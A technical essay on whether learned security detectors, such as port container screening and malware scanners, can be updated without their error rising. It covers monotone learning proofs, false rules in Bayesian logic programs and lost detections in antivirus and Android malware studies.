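The algorithm's stability does not slow its learning. Hanneke proved that after *m* examples its average overall error is at most a constant times *d*/*m*, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class of shapes can label in every possible way (four, for boxes in two features). Apart from the constant, no learner can guarantee better for every source. Hanneke's proof uses the fact that each new set of mistakes lies inside the previous one, which also means there are no negative flips.

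The closure algorithm requires shapes whose overlaps have the same shape. Boxes qualify because two overlapping boxes share a smaller box. Exact-match lists of at most *d* files also qualify, because the files that two lists share form another such list. Linear detectors don't qualify. With two features, each one raises alarms on a half-plane, and two half-planes can overlap in a wedge. Hanneke says that learners whose mistakes only shrink need "a very special kind of concept space", and real malware may not fit one. If two families of malicious files sit in opposite corners of the feature space, the smallest box around both also contains every benign file between them, even if every training label is correct.

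### Correct labels are not enough

Most learners also change open verdicts, and correct examples can then make them worse even when their rules have the right shape. Suppose files are malicious when they score above 0.5, with benign files spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and malicious files from 0.5 to 1. Many learners put the threshold halfway between the highest benign example and the lowest malicious one. With a benign example at 0.4 and a malicious one at 0.6, the threshold is 0.5, which makes no errors. Adding a correctly labelled malicious file at 0.52 moves the threshold to 0.46 and raises the false alarm rate from zero to 8%. The closure algorithm puts the threshold at the lowest malicious example, so the same file cuts its missed alarm rate from 20% to 4%.

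*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies how much correct examples can harm a learner. In its model, an adversary looks at *n* randomly drawn examples and adds more, choosing the cases but not the labels. All the known learners with the best possible average error on arbitrary classes get worse when these examples are added. One of them, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, has an average error of 25% on a class of VC dimension 1 when the adversary adds *n* examples. Learners that take a majority vote over large subsets of the data are harmed less, but a fixed number of added examples can still raise their error from the order of *d*/*n* to the order of *d* log(*n*/*d*)/*n*, where *d* is the VC dimension.

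Simpler learners that pick any rule in the class that fits all the data keep their guarantee of an average error of order *d* log(*n*/*d*)/*n*, however many examples the adversary adds. Larsen and colleagues explain that an adversary who can't change labels can't add an example that the true rule gets wrong. That guarantee is only an upper limit, and the error can rise without exceeding it, as the halfway threshold shows. The closure algorithm does better on the shapes it can handle. The random examples alone bring its average error down to the order of *d*/*n*, and added correct examples can only reduce it.

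### Monotone on average

In their 1996 textbook, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi called a learning rule "smart" if, for every source, its overall error never rises on average as training data are added. They conjectured that no consistent rule is smart. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) explain the intuition in *Monotone Learning*. A consistent learner must be able to approximate any pattern, so it has to try more complex rules as data arrive, and it may do worse for a while each time it moves to a more complex one.

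The conjecture stood for 25 years, until Pestov constructed a counterexample. His learner divides all possible cases into cells and decides each cell by majority vote. With a fixed set of cells, more examples never raise the average error. But a fixed set can't capture patterns finer than its cells, so a consistent learner has to split cells, and a split can raise the error.

Let *p* be the share of harmful cases in a cell and *n* the number of examples that vote there, with *n* odd to avoid ties. The average error in the cell is

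$$L(p,n) = p\,P(\text{majority normal}) + (1-p)\,P(\text{majority harmful}).$$

With *p* = 10% and three votes, the error is 12.2%. If the cell is split into equal halves, one with 20% harmful cases and the other with none, and each half has three votes, the error is 26.2% in the first half and zero in the second. The average is 13.1%, so the error has gone up even though twice as many examples are voting.

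"Normal" is the best verdict in both halves, so the split could not help. It only left the mixed half to a vote that is wrong more often. Pestov describes the same effect using the curve of *L* against *p*, which bends upwards near *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, so the average of two points there lies above the curve.

With five votes in each half, this split would not raise the error, which would be 11.7%. But for some sources, a split can raise the error even with more votes. Suppose 1% of a cell's cases lie in a corner where 40% are harmful, and all the others are normal. Three votes over the whole cell give an error of 0.405%. If the learner splits off the corner and uses five votes in each part, the error rises to 0.463%. For any number of votes, splitting off a small enough corner raises the error in the same way.

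Pestov's solution is to split a cell only after checking that its labels are diverse enough. If the harmful share is at least some ε and at most 1 − ε, then with enough votes in each new cell no split can raise the average error. The learner proceeds in stages:

1. At first there is one cell, and every case gets the label of the first example.
2. At each stage, the learner sets aside new examples, without their labels, to mark where it could split the cells.
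3. A separate block of examples measures the share of harmful labels in each cell. The learner splits a cell only if the share lies between ε and 1 − ε.
4. Another block votes on the verdict in each of the resulting cells.
5. If a block leaves any cell with too few examples, the learner keeps its old verdicts.

The limit ε shrinks from stage to stage, so the learner eventually splits every cell that needs splitting and is therefore consistent. The test in step 3 sometimes approves a split by mistake. But as the test block grows, such mistakes become so unlikely in a cell with few harmful cases that the damage is smaller than the improvement from more votes.

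The learner ignores new data between stages, and the stages are very long. Pestov lets the designer choose how likely a block is to leave some cell with too few examples. If that chance is 10% at the first revision, the sample sizes in the proof require more than a million examples before the revision. A port that labels 50 containers a day would wait over 60 years. Pestov needed these sizes only for a proof, and smaller ones might work, but he gives no practical schedule.

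### Converting any learner

Bousquet and colleagues found a more general method, which turns any learner into one whose average error never rises. It trains the original learner on larger and larger portions of the data. Each time, it compares the new candidate with the current detector on a fresh block of examples and switches only if the candidate's error is lower by a set margin.

Such a test sometimes approves a worse candidate. If the current detector $h_0$ has error $L(h_0)$, the candidate $h_1$ has a higher error $L(h_1)$, and the test approves it with probability *q*, the average error becomes

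$$q\,L(h_1) + (1-q)\,L(h_0) > L(h_0).$$

A stricter test makes the rise smaller but can't remove it unless *q* is zero, and then the detector never improves.

Bousquet and colleagues avoid this problem by deliberately making every detector slightly worse, by an amount that shrinks as data accumulate. With probability 1/(2√*n*), where *n* is the size of the latest block, their method picks at random between the detector and its exact opposite, which raises alarms on exactly the cases that the detector clears. The average error of this random choice is 50%. In the remaining runs, the method uses whichever of the two does better on the data, which keeps the average error of those runs at or below 50%. The random choice can therefore never lower the method's overall average error.

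Each block is four times as large as the one before. When the block size goes from 4,096 to 16,384, the probability of the random choice falls from 0.78% to 0.39%. This 0.39-point reduction in the handicap offsets the risk that the test approves a worse candidate at the larger size, which is at most 0.39%.

The converted learner is consistent if the original one was, but it learns slowly. After *m* examples, its average error is at most the original learner's error at some size between about *m*/30 and *m*, plus a term of order √(log *m*/*m*). Ignoring its constant factor, that term is about 1.9 percentage points at *m* = 30,000 and doesn't fall to 0.01% until *m* is about two billion. At the port, even a detector that never raises an alarm has an overall error of only 0.01%.

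The margin is also too wide for a good detector to be replaced. With a block of 16,384 examples, a candidate's overall error must be at least 4.5 percentage points lower than the current detector's. The port's detector has an overall error of about 0.4%, so no candidate could replace it at this stage. The next chance to switch comes when the total number of examples grows from 38,229 to 152,917, which takes over six years at 50 a day.

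### A falling bound

Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, concluded that even ordinary learners are monotone if they choose from a limited class of rules and pick the one with the fewest mistakes on the training data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework for guarantees that a learner's error is probably close to the best in its class. For a class of |*H*| rules, the standard result is that after *m* examples the error is within ε of the best with probability at least

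$$1 - 2|H|\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Li and colleagues treated this expression as a probability distribution for the excess error and proved that the distribution moves towards zero as *m* grows. They also give a version for infinite classes of finite VC dimension. In their experiments on three classical learning problems, the average error fell.

But they proved only that a bound falls, and the actual error can still rise. This can happen even in a class of two rules, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does. If 10% of cases are harmful and the learner chooses "never" in a tie, its average error is 18.0% after one example, 10.8% after two and 12.2% after three. The bound is too loose to reflect such changes. For a class of a million rules and 150 examples, one of the cases that Li and colleagues plot, it does not guarantee an excess error below 44%.

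### What the averages leave out

The proofs by Pestov and by Bousquet and colleagues show that the average error never rises. But with the converted learner, the error curve for a single run, which Viering and Loog call an individual learning curve, can still jump. The test may approve a worse candidate, and at a block size of 16,384 there is about a 0.2% chance that the port gets the opposite of its detector. Other methods aim for error that, with high probability, never rises, which is closer to what an operator needs.

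The proofs also concern overall error. If neither error rate may rise, the 1996 conjecture is true, even for averages. Consider a source where all containers look identical and 40% are harmful. The best rule for this source is never to raise an alarm, so a consistent learner's average missed alarm rate must approach 100%. Since that rate may never rise, it must be 100% from the start. The learner therefore never raises an alarm, whatever examples it receives. But the same examples could have come from a source where 60% of the containers are harmful. There the learner is wrong 60% of the time, while always raising an alarm would be wrong only 40% of the time, so the learner isn't consistent.

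Finally, the proofs assume all examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. Mhammedi allows examples to depend on earlier ones, as long as each possible rule keeps the same expected loss, and suggests this is the weakest condition under which the question makes sense. Drift violates even this weaker condition. For example, even an exact-match list misses more files over time if attackers stop using the files on it.

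### Regret

Ross and Bagnell work without any assumption about the source. In their setting, the learner chooses a rule $h_i$ after seeing *i* − 1 examples and then incurs a loss $f(h_i, z_i)$ on the next example, $z_i$, which an adversary may have picked. After *m* examples, its regret is

$$R_m = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(h_i, z_i) - \min_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(h, z_i),$$

the learner's total loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. A learner has no regret if $R_m/m$ stays below a limit that shrinks to zero as *m* grows, on every sequence of examples.

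Ross and Bagnell call a learner online stable if adding the newest example to its training set changes its loss on that example by at most some ε(*m*), which shrinks to zero as the number of examples *m* grows. They proved that such a learner has no regret if it minimises its total loss on past examples, with or without a suitably fading penalty for complexity. Without the penalty, the average regret after *m* examples is at most the average of ε(1) to ε(*m*). If ε(*i*) = 1/*i*, this bound is about 0.001 after 10,000 examples. When each verdict is scored only as right or wrong, the loss changes by 0 or 1, so a stable learner generally has to randomise its choice of rule.

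Unlike the results on averages, the guarantee covers every run, including hostile ones. But it limits only total regret, which can stay low even when the detector fails badly. An average regret of 0.01 over 10,000 examples allows 100 more complete failures than the best fixed rule would have. These could all come in a row, so at a port that labels 50 containers a day, the detector could get every verdict wrong for two days. If 1 in 10,000 containers is harmful, the 10,000 examples would include about one, so a detector could miss every threat and stay well within the limit.

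The comparison with the best fixed rule can also be too lenient. If the threats change so much that every fixed rule is wrong 30% of the time, a learner with no regret may be wrong 30% of the time too. Online stability also doesn't limit how an update affects other cases. The loss on the newest container may hardly change while the detector reverses its classification of thousands of others.

Jändel and colleagues considered using these conditions to test their own detector, which learned a Bayesian logic program, a set of logical rules with probabilities attached. Nobody knew whether any method of that family had no regret. Even if theirs did, the detector would have been guaranteed to become good enough only after some unknown number of examples. Estimates of that number existed mainly for learners with a convex loss, whereas their learner searched step by step through a space of rule sets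 with many local optima. They therefore tried a rule of thumb based on how long each learned set of rules lasted as new data arrived.

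## False rules that pass for stable ones

Jändel and colleagues tested their rule of thumb on an artificial problem with a known answer. The learner went through a long series of rules unrelated to that answer, and the later ones came close to showing every sign of stability.

### A rule with probabilities

Kersting and De Raedt's *Bayesian Logic Programs* uses height as an example. One rule makes a person's height depend on their parents' heights, with probabilities given by a bell curve centred on the parents' average. If the parents measure 164 and 173 cm, the child's expected height is 168.5 cm. The same rule applies to every family, while an ordinary Bayesian network would need a new diagram for each family tree.

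A rule at a port might base the probability that a container is anomalous on two features: whether its sender is new and whether its route makes commercial sense. The list of features is the rule's structure. A table gives a probability for each combination of their values, so two yes-or-no features need four entries.

The learner starts from some rule and tries adding a feature or removing one. It keeps a change if the new rule makes the training labels more probable, and it stops when no single change helps. Whenever an example arrives, it repeats the search on the enlarged training set.

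The rule of thumb consists of three signs that such a learner has settled on a good rule:

1. The current structure has lasted longer than the maintenance interval.
2. Recent changes to the structure have been small.
3. Each structure lasts longer than the one before.

### Fitting the labels by chance

In the toy problem, each case is labeled normal or anomalous. It has one informative feature, which agrees with the label 80% of the time, and *n* irrelevant features, which are coin flips. The best rule uses only the informative feature and is right on 80% of new cases. Jändel and colleagues started the learner with this rule.

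With little training data, some irrelevant features happen to match the labels. In the paper's illustration, the learner adds four such features (17, 34, 47 and 61) because each one improves the fit. Together they reproduce every training label, so the learner can drop the informative feature without making any training errors. The resulting rule is right on only half of new cases.

Jändel and colleagues call such a rule a false predictor. It uses only irrelevant features and gets every training label right. To count them, they allowed only the entries "normal" and "anomalous" in the tables. A rule with *s* features has 2ˢ patterns of feature values and two possible entries for each, so there are $2^{2^s}$ possible tables. For four features, that is 65,536. Each table has an even chance of being right about each example, so the expected number of false predictors with *s* features after *m*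 examples is

$$N = \binom{n}{s}\,2^{2^s-m}.$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose *s* features from *n*. With 12 irrelevant features and 20 examples, the formula gives about 31 false predictors that use four features each.

The paper concludes that false predictors are "ubiquitous", for example with *n* = 20, *s* = 10 and *m* = 1,000. The formula gives an average of about 3 trillion, but this average is a poor guide to a typical run. Ten features have 1,024 patterns, so about 360 of the 1,000 examples repeat an earlier pattern. A false predictor exists only if every repeat has the same label as before. The chance that this happens for even one choice of ten features is below 1 in 10⁹⁰. If it did happen, hundreds of patterns would still be unseen, and a predictor could assign any label to each of them. That one run would therefore have enough false predictors to pull the average up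 to 3 trillion.

The conclusion does hold for longer rules. All 20 features together have over a million possible patterns. With 1,000 examples, there is a 79% chance that no two contradict each other, so at least one false predictor survives in most runs.

### When the last false rule fails

A table over all *n* irrelevant features fits the training set perfectly until two examples agree on all of those features but have different labels. No table over those features can fit both examples, so the false phase ends at the first such pair.

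This is a version of the birthday problem, which asks how many people it takes before two share a birthday. Two examples have the same pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and half of such pairs have different labels. Since *m* examples form about *m*²/2 pairs,

$$P(\text{no contradiction after } m \text{ examples}) \approx e^{-m^2/2^{\,n+2}}, \qquad \text{mean length of the false phase} \approx \sqrt{\pi\,2^n}.$$

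For *n* = 12, the birthday calculation gives a mean of 113 examples to escape, with a standard deviation of 59. In the experiment, the learner took 116 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 61. By the paper's own formula, half of all runs have escaped after $2^{n/2+1}$ examples, or 128. That is slightly too high, since the birthday calculation gives 107, but both formulas double with every two additional irrelevant features.

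The doubling makes the false phase very long. At a port that labels 50 containers a day, it would last about 36 days with 20 irrelevant features and over three years with 30. The phase lasts even longer when threats are rare, because two examples with the same pattern then seldom have different labels. If 1% of the examples are harmful instead of half, the phase lasts about 600 examples with 12 irrelevant features.

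### The experiment

Jändel and colleagues used 12 irrelevant features. They added examples one at a time and searched for the best-fitting rule after each one. They stopped a run when the learner found the true rule, so their averages over 1,000 runs describe only false rules. The last column of the table below comes from the birthday calculation and gives the share of runs still in the false phase at the start of each range.

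| Training examples | Average features in the rule | Average lifetime of a structure (examples) | Runs still in the false phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 100% |
| 40–59 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 91% |
| 100–119 | 10.9 | 34.8 | 55% |
| 160–179 | 11.6 | 63.4 | 21% |
| 220–239 | 11.9 | 126 | 5% |

Each new structure differed from the previous one by about one feature on average, whatever the size of the training set, so the second sign was always present. The third was too, because structures kept lasting longer. The first depends on the maintenance interval. At 50 examples a day, a structure that lasts for 126 examples outlasts a two-day interval but not a monthly one. With more irrelevant features, a structure could outlast a monthly interval too.

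Long false rules last because new examples seldom test them. A rule with 12 features has 4,096 possible patterns, so after 100 examples the next one has only a 2.4% chance of repeating a known pattern and a 1.2% chance of contradicting the rule. If the pattern is new, the learner adds an entry to the table and keeps the rule's structure. A short false rule is soon contradicted, and the learner replaces it with a longer one. This is why successive rules last longer even though they get no better at classifying new cases.

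The longest lifetimes in the table also come from unusual runs, since about 95% of runs escape within 220 examples. But an operator can't tell whether the port is in one of those unusual runs.

All three signs measure how long a rule lasts, not whether it is right about cases the learner has not yet used. Testing rules on such cases would quickly expose the false ones in the toy problem. On 20 fresh cases, the true rule gets 16 right on average, while a false rule gets at least 16 right in only 0.6% of tests. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) builds this kind of test into a system where an AI proposes changes to monitoring rules. A proposed rule takes effect only if cases that arrive after its selection support it.

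### A penalty for long rules

The result depends heavily on the experiment's lack of a penalty on long rules. Jändel and colleagues mention that KReator, a toolkit for such programs, limits a rule to three features by default. There are 220 ways to choose three of the 12 irrelevant features and 256 tables for each choice, which makes 56,320 candidate rules. After 20 examples, the chance that any of them still fits is at most about 5%, so the limit would end the false phase after about 20 examples instead of 116.

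A softer penalty also works in the toy problem. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes overfitted rule sets as overly large, with extra rules added just to cover noisy examples. To avoid this, it chooses the rules that minimise the total length of the rules and the training data encoded with them. For 100 examples of the toy problem, the true rule takes about 6 bits and its exceptions about 72, for a total of about 78. The chance that any rule of 80 bits or less fits all 100 labels using only irrelevant features is below 1 in 500,000, so the penalty would almost always reject the false rules.

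Without a penalty, false rules would last much longer in realistic tables. Jändel and colleagues expected false rules to last longer if the tables held probabilities, because a single contradiction would then only weaken a rule. They did not test this, but a calculation supports them. A table of probabilities over all 12 irrelevant features fits the training labels better than the true rule does until about 13,000 examples have arrived, when each pattern has appeared about three times.

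They object to penalties because nobody knows in advance how complex the right rule is. A strong penalty could also remove the main advantage of relational methods, their ability to describe complicated relationships. The toy problem can't settle this, because its true rule is about as short as a rule can be.

In security, a rule can be too short. *Online Symbolic Learning of Policies for Explainable Security*, by Drozdov, Law and colleagues, describes a system called OLAPH that learns which network requests to allow. In their example, the shortest rule that fits the data allows everything from one computer, including requests nobody has seen it make. The longest rule lists every detail, down to temporary port numbers, and would block ordinary requests. OLAPH therefore penalises rules for being shorter or longer than a target length, which someone still has to set.

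### Are relational methods the problem?

Jändel and colleagues blamed the huge number of possible tables on relational learning, but a better explanation is that the learner was too flexible for the amount of data it had. Their toy problem contains no relations, only rows of yes-or-no features. They wrote that non-relational methods would not have so many possible tables, but any method that can store a separate verdict for every combination of features, such as a deep decision tree, has the same $2^{2^s}$ possibilities.

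They also concluded that only non-relational methods with a convex loss and a known rate of convergence could guarantee stability. If "stability" here means universal stability, a convex loss is not enough, since the one-parameter fit described earlier has one and its average error keeps rising from time to time. A convex loss is also not necessary, since the closure algorithm doesn't use one and still meets the strict requirement when the labels are correct and the harmful class has the right shape.

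Relational methods can have a different kind of guarantee. *VC-Dimension Based Generalization Bounds for Relational Learning* (Kuželka, Wang and Schockaert, 2018) proves limits on the error of statistics that a learner estimates from a sample of a larger network of objects and relations, such as a social network. Earlier limits depended on the number of possible rules and were often too loose to be useful, which is the same problem that $2^{2^s}$ tables create. The new limits depend on a version of the VC dimension instead. Like other such limits, they allow the error to rise as long as it stays below them.

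### Learners that wait for evidence

Later rule learners reduce the problem by changing a rule only when enough data support the change. Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2016), in *Online Learning of Event Definitions*, present OLED, which learns when people in surveillance video are meeting or moving together. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and scores the possible additions as data arrive. It adds the best one when its lead over the second best exceeds

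$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where *N* is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong choice. With δ = 1 in 100,000, the value in the experiments, a lead of 10 percentage points is enough after 576 examples.

This approach would work well on the toy problem. The informative feature is right in 80% of the cases where it is present, and each irrelevant feature in 50%. A 30-point lead is enough to decide between them after about 64 examples, and an irrelevant feature would rarely get that far ahead by chance. OLED also keeps the existing rule when no addition is clearly better, although when two additions are nearly tied, it picks one without waiting for the full evidence.

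The formula assumes that examples are independent, but in surveillance data they rarely are. OLED treats each pair of consecutive video frames as a separate example. At 40 milliseconds per frame, 576 examples cover 23 seconds of video, which may show the same two people throughout. *Online Probabilistic Theory Revision from Examples with ProPPR* uses the same bound to decide whether to revise a relational model, and acknowledges that relational examples in a stream may not be independent.

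OLED's successor, WOLED, gives each rule a weight and prefers simple rules. Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2021), in *Online Learning Probabilistic Event Calculus Theories in Answer Set Programming*, compared the two using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of events found and runs from 0 to 1. For meetings in the video data, hand-written rules scored 0.735, OLED 0.782 and WOLED 0.887. Both learners scored 0.98 at detecting suspicious meetings between ships off Brest, but those labels came from a hand-written rule, so the learners only recovered a rule experts already knew.

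### The same rule every time

A newer study also makes the video results look less secure. Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in *XLOG*, trained a rule learner ten times on the same collection of videos, each time leaving out a different tenth for testing. All ten times, it chose the rule that a meeting starts when both people are active and close together. The F1 score was 0.73.

Dubrovin and colleagues then found duplicates in the data and scenes that appeared in both the training and the test videos. After they removed the duplicates and kept each family of scenes together, the score fell to zero. In nine of the ten rounds, one of their two search methods chose a different rule, which required both people to be inactive and close together. That rule raised 106 false alarms and missed all 1,812 frames that showed a meeting. A single family of scenes contained 1,323 of those frames,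 so the learner had found a pattern that held only in that family.

Their other search method included a test for chance patterns. It shuffled the training labels 1,000 times, recorded the best score any candidate rule got on each shuffled set, and accepted a rule only if its score on the real labels beat 95% of those scores. In the toy problem, this test would reject false predictors for most of the false phase, because some rule would also fit the shuffled labels perfectly. On the cleaned videos, the method returned no rule for the start of a meeting in nine rounds. In the tenth, it accepted the original rule, that both people are active and close together, which raised 120 false alarms and found no meetings. A rule that passes this test is unlikely to be a chance pattern, but it may still fail in other places.

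Security data contain many patterns of this second kind, often called shortcuts. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites work in which decision trees for network intrusions routinely learned temporary details such as port numbers instead of how attacks behave. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that a simple classifier scored well at finding vulnerable code using only word counts, with no information about what the program does. More data from the same source would eventually eliminate the toy problem's false predictors but would make a shortcut look more reliable.

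### Expert knowledge and human review

Jändel and colleagues did not expect any change to the learning algorithm to solve the problem. A better search would not help, because false predictors often fit the training data best. They advised operators to use a loss function that reflects what the site needs, and to approve a detector only if it shows the three signs of stability, performs well enough in practice, agrees with what is known about the domain, and makes sense to a human expert. The expert repeats this review in every maintenance interval.

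The toy problem suggests that domain knowledge can help a lot. If an expert can rule out six of the 12 irrelevant features beforehand, the false phase shrinks from 113 examples to about 14. Some later systems, such as *OSLα* (an online learner for another family of relational models), use background knowledge to limit the structures they consider.

Experts can also remove shortcuts that no amount of data would expose. *Facade* (2024) describes an insider-threat detector trained to tell real pairs of an action and its context from artificial ones. The paper shows that badly chosen features let a model do this perfectly without detecting any malicious activity. Web requests, for instance, often contain cookies that identify the user, so the designers took care to exclude such clues.

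Human review of the finished rules is less dependable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes experiments in which people judged which of two rules was more plausible. They did not prefer shorter rules on any of four datasets, and they significantly preferred longer ones on two. A false rule with 12 features might therefore convince a reviewer more than the true rule with one.

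Reviewing rules at maintenance checks also doesn't prevent a detector from adopting a false rule between checks. The learner in the toy problem began with the true rule, as if an expert had just approved it, and then abandoned that rule. OLAPH addresses this by showing a person how the new rules differ from the old ones and applying them only after approval, but a detector that runs unattended has no one to approve the changes.

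Another option is to fix the detector's rules between checks and let only their weights change. Dubrovin and colleagues tried this on the ship data from Brest, choosing the candidate rules in advance and learning only their weights, in one pass through the training data in time order. The predictions were exactly the same as after repeated training on the whole set. The labels again came from a known rule, so the result is weak evidence about new threats. Such a detector can't add a feature by accident, but if smugglers start using a method that none of its rules covers, it can't learn to recognise that method before the next check.

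## Cases lost while the average improves

Universal stability limits only a detector's two error rates, so it permits an update that lowers both but misses a threat that the previous version caught. A better average does little for a company infected by a virus that last month's scanner would have stopped. An operator has to count such losses separately from the improvements to find out how often they happen.

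### Counting gains and losses

Suppose an operator runs the old and new versions on the same *N* cases with known answers. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of the *N* cases that went from right to wrong, and the positive flip rate (PFR) is the share that went from wrong to right. If $A_{old}$ and $A_{new}$ are the shares that each version judges correctly, then

$$A_{new} = A_{old} - \text{NFR} + \text{PFR}.$$

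In continual learning, a model learns from successive batches of data without full access to the earlier ones. Researchers in that field call a fall in accuracy on earlier data forgetting. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, rearrange the equation to get

$$\text{forgetting} = A_{old} - A_{new} = \text{NFR} - \text{PFR}.$$

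The usual definition of forgetting compares the new version with the best earlier one, so the formula holds only if the version just replaced was the best so far.

Two updates with the same forgetting can lose very different numbers of cases. Suppose the old version judges six of ten files correctly. After one update, the detector gets one of those six wrong and two of the other four right. After a different update, it gets three of the six wrong and all of the other four right. Both new versions judge seven files correctly, so forgetting is −10% for both, an improvement. But the negative flip rate is 10% for the first update and 30% for the second.

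Forgetting is the rise in the missed alarm rate when measured only on harmful cases, and the rise in the false alarm rate when measured only on normal cases. Universal stability therefore requires only that negative flips never outnumber positive flips in either group. A scanner meets this requirement even if, at every update, it stops detecting 3% of all malware and starts detecting a different 3%.

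An operator can also find an upper bound on the damage without knowing which verdicts are correct. A detector has only two possible verdicts, so whenever two versions disagree, exactly one of them is right. The share of cases on which they disagree is therefore the negative flip rate (NFR) plus the positive flip rate (PFR), so the NFR can't be higher than that share.

### Lost detections in antivirus engines

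Antivirus engines show that a low average error can hide many flips. For *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes*, Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2013) used decoy computers to collect 2,185 malicious files over 135 days. Every day they submitted every file collected so far to VirusTotal, which at the time ran each file through up to 46 vendors' engines. They counted a loss whenever an engine missed a file it had detected the day before.

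Trend Micro's HouseCall engine missed only 0.36% of the files in its daily scans, the tenth-lowest rate, but it stopped detecting 537 files, about a quarter of the collection, at least once. Each lapse lasted less than two daily scans on average. Panda's engine missed only 0.10% but lost 33 files a total of 85 times, so it lost some of them repeatedly. Comodo's and AVG's engines never lost a file.

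Gashi and colleagues suggest that a vendor may withdraw a signature because it causes false alarms, or may replace many specific signatures with a few general ones to speed up scanning. In the first case, the vendor deliberately accepts a negative flip on malware in return for positive flips on harmless files.

Losses were still common several years later. Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, studied 28,875 malicious samples from 2017 and 2018 and rescanned newly discovered ones daily for 30 days. Every antivirus product in the study stopped detecting some samples it had detected earlier.

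Neither study isolates the effect of learning. In the 2013 study, VirusTotal ran only the signature engines, so a full product might have caught a lost file by other means. Unstable engines can also damage detectors that learn from their verdicts. Zhu, Shi and colleagues note in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* that researchers rely heavily on VirusTotal to label malware, although its engines often disagree. If only one engine detects a file and then drops the signature, a researcher who labels the file the next day may record it as harmless.

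### Android detectors updated every quarter

Ghiani and colleagues measured flips in detectors that do learn, using two collections of Android apps. ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and TESSERACT has about 237,000 from 2014 to 2018. They split each collection into three-month periods and updated the detector after each period, training on 80% of that period's apps and testing on the rest. The main detector was a small neural network that received a list of the characteristics present in each app.

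They compared two simple approaches with five continual-learning methods. The simple ones were to continue training on new data only, which they call naive, and to continue training on the new data together with all past data. The five methods work as follows:

- Replay mixes 200 stored examples from earlier periods into the training data.
- A-GEM also stores 200 examples, but uses them to steer each training step away from changes that would harm performance on old data.
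- EWC and SI estimate how important each of the network's parameters was for earlier data and penalise changes to the important ones.
- LwF ("learning without forgetting") uses distillation, which trains the new version to imitate the old version's outputs.

The table gives the average share of malware lost at each update and the share caught, on test apps from the current and all earlier periods. The methods in the last two rows add a penalty on flips.

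| Training method | ELSA: lost | ELSA: caught | TESSERACT: lost | TESSERACT: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| All past data | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |
| Replay | 2.76% | 83.2% | 2.28% | 85.7% |
| A-GEM | 3.46% | 83.5% | 2.83% | 85.1% |
| EWC | 3.38% | 83.9% | 2.93% | 84.9% |
| SI | 3.40% | 83.9% | 2.92% | 85.0% |
| LwF | 1.48% | 84.5% | 1.87% | 84.6% |
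| SI with flip penalty | 1.19% | 83.1% | 1.75% | 81.2% |
| LwF, replay and flip penalty | 1.01% | 80.3% | 1.09% | 80.6% |

A loss of 3.17% per update adds up to about 13 lost detections a year for every 100 malicious apps, counting an app twice if the detector regains it and loses it again. A linear detector lost up to 6.4% per update, and a deeper network that reads an app's sequence of instructions lost 7.1% when it trained only on new data.

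EWC and SI did no better than training on new data alone. The results were so similar, especially on TESSERACT, that the penalty weight of 0.001 may have been too small to matter. Penalizing parameter changes is also an indirect way to preserve verdicts, since even a small parameter change can flip a borderline verdict.

Harmless apps flipped less often, at 0.48% per update on ELSA with new data only, but even this rate produces many false alarms when threats are rare. In a store with a million harmless apps and 100 malicious ones, such an update would lose about three detections and create 4,800 new false alarms, although it would also clear some old ones.

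The real rates may be higher because the experiment leaves out the apps that are hardest to classify. The ELSA dataset counts an app as malicious if at least ten VirusTotal engines detected it and as harmless if none did, and it excludes apps detected by one to nine engines. Ghiani and colleagues also assume that all the labels are correct.

### A penalty for abandoning correct verdicts

The flip penalty in the table comes from image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a different group from the one behind the learning-curve database, add a term to the usual training loss:

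$$\sum_i \ell\big(f_{new}(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta\,c_i\big]\cdot\tfrac12\,\big\lVert f_{new}(x_i) - f_{old}(x_i)\big\rVert^2.$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss, which is high when the new version's output $f_{new}(x_i)$ differs from the correct label $y_i$. The second sum measures how far the new version's raw scores have moved from the old version's, and λ determines how much the second sum counts. Every training example gets the basic weight α. If the old version classified the example correctly, $c_i$ is 1 and the example gets the extra weight β. Otherwise $c_i$ is 0.

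Suppose α = 1, β = 5, and any score above zero raises an alarm. The old detector gives a malicious file a score of 2, and the new one gives it 0.5. Half the squared difference is 1.125. Because the old verdict was right, the weight is 6 and the penalty is 6.75, even though the file still raises an alarm. If the old verdict had been wrong, the same change in score would have led to a penalty of only 1.125. The penalty therefore discourages score changes on files the old detector classified correctly, even before the verdict flips.

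It might seem better to set α to zero and imitate the old version only where it was right. Yan and colleagues tried this by training the same type of network twice on the same 1,000-class image collection, from different random starting points:

| α | β | Error of new version | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.5% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.5% | 2.4% |
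| 1 | 20 | 33.6% | 6.9% |

Imitating only the correct verdicts barely helped. Yan and colleagues explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples before it can reproduce the correct part. Ordinary distillation (β = 0) did better, and adding weight for correct verdicts did better still, but too much weight worsened the results in both columns.

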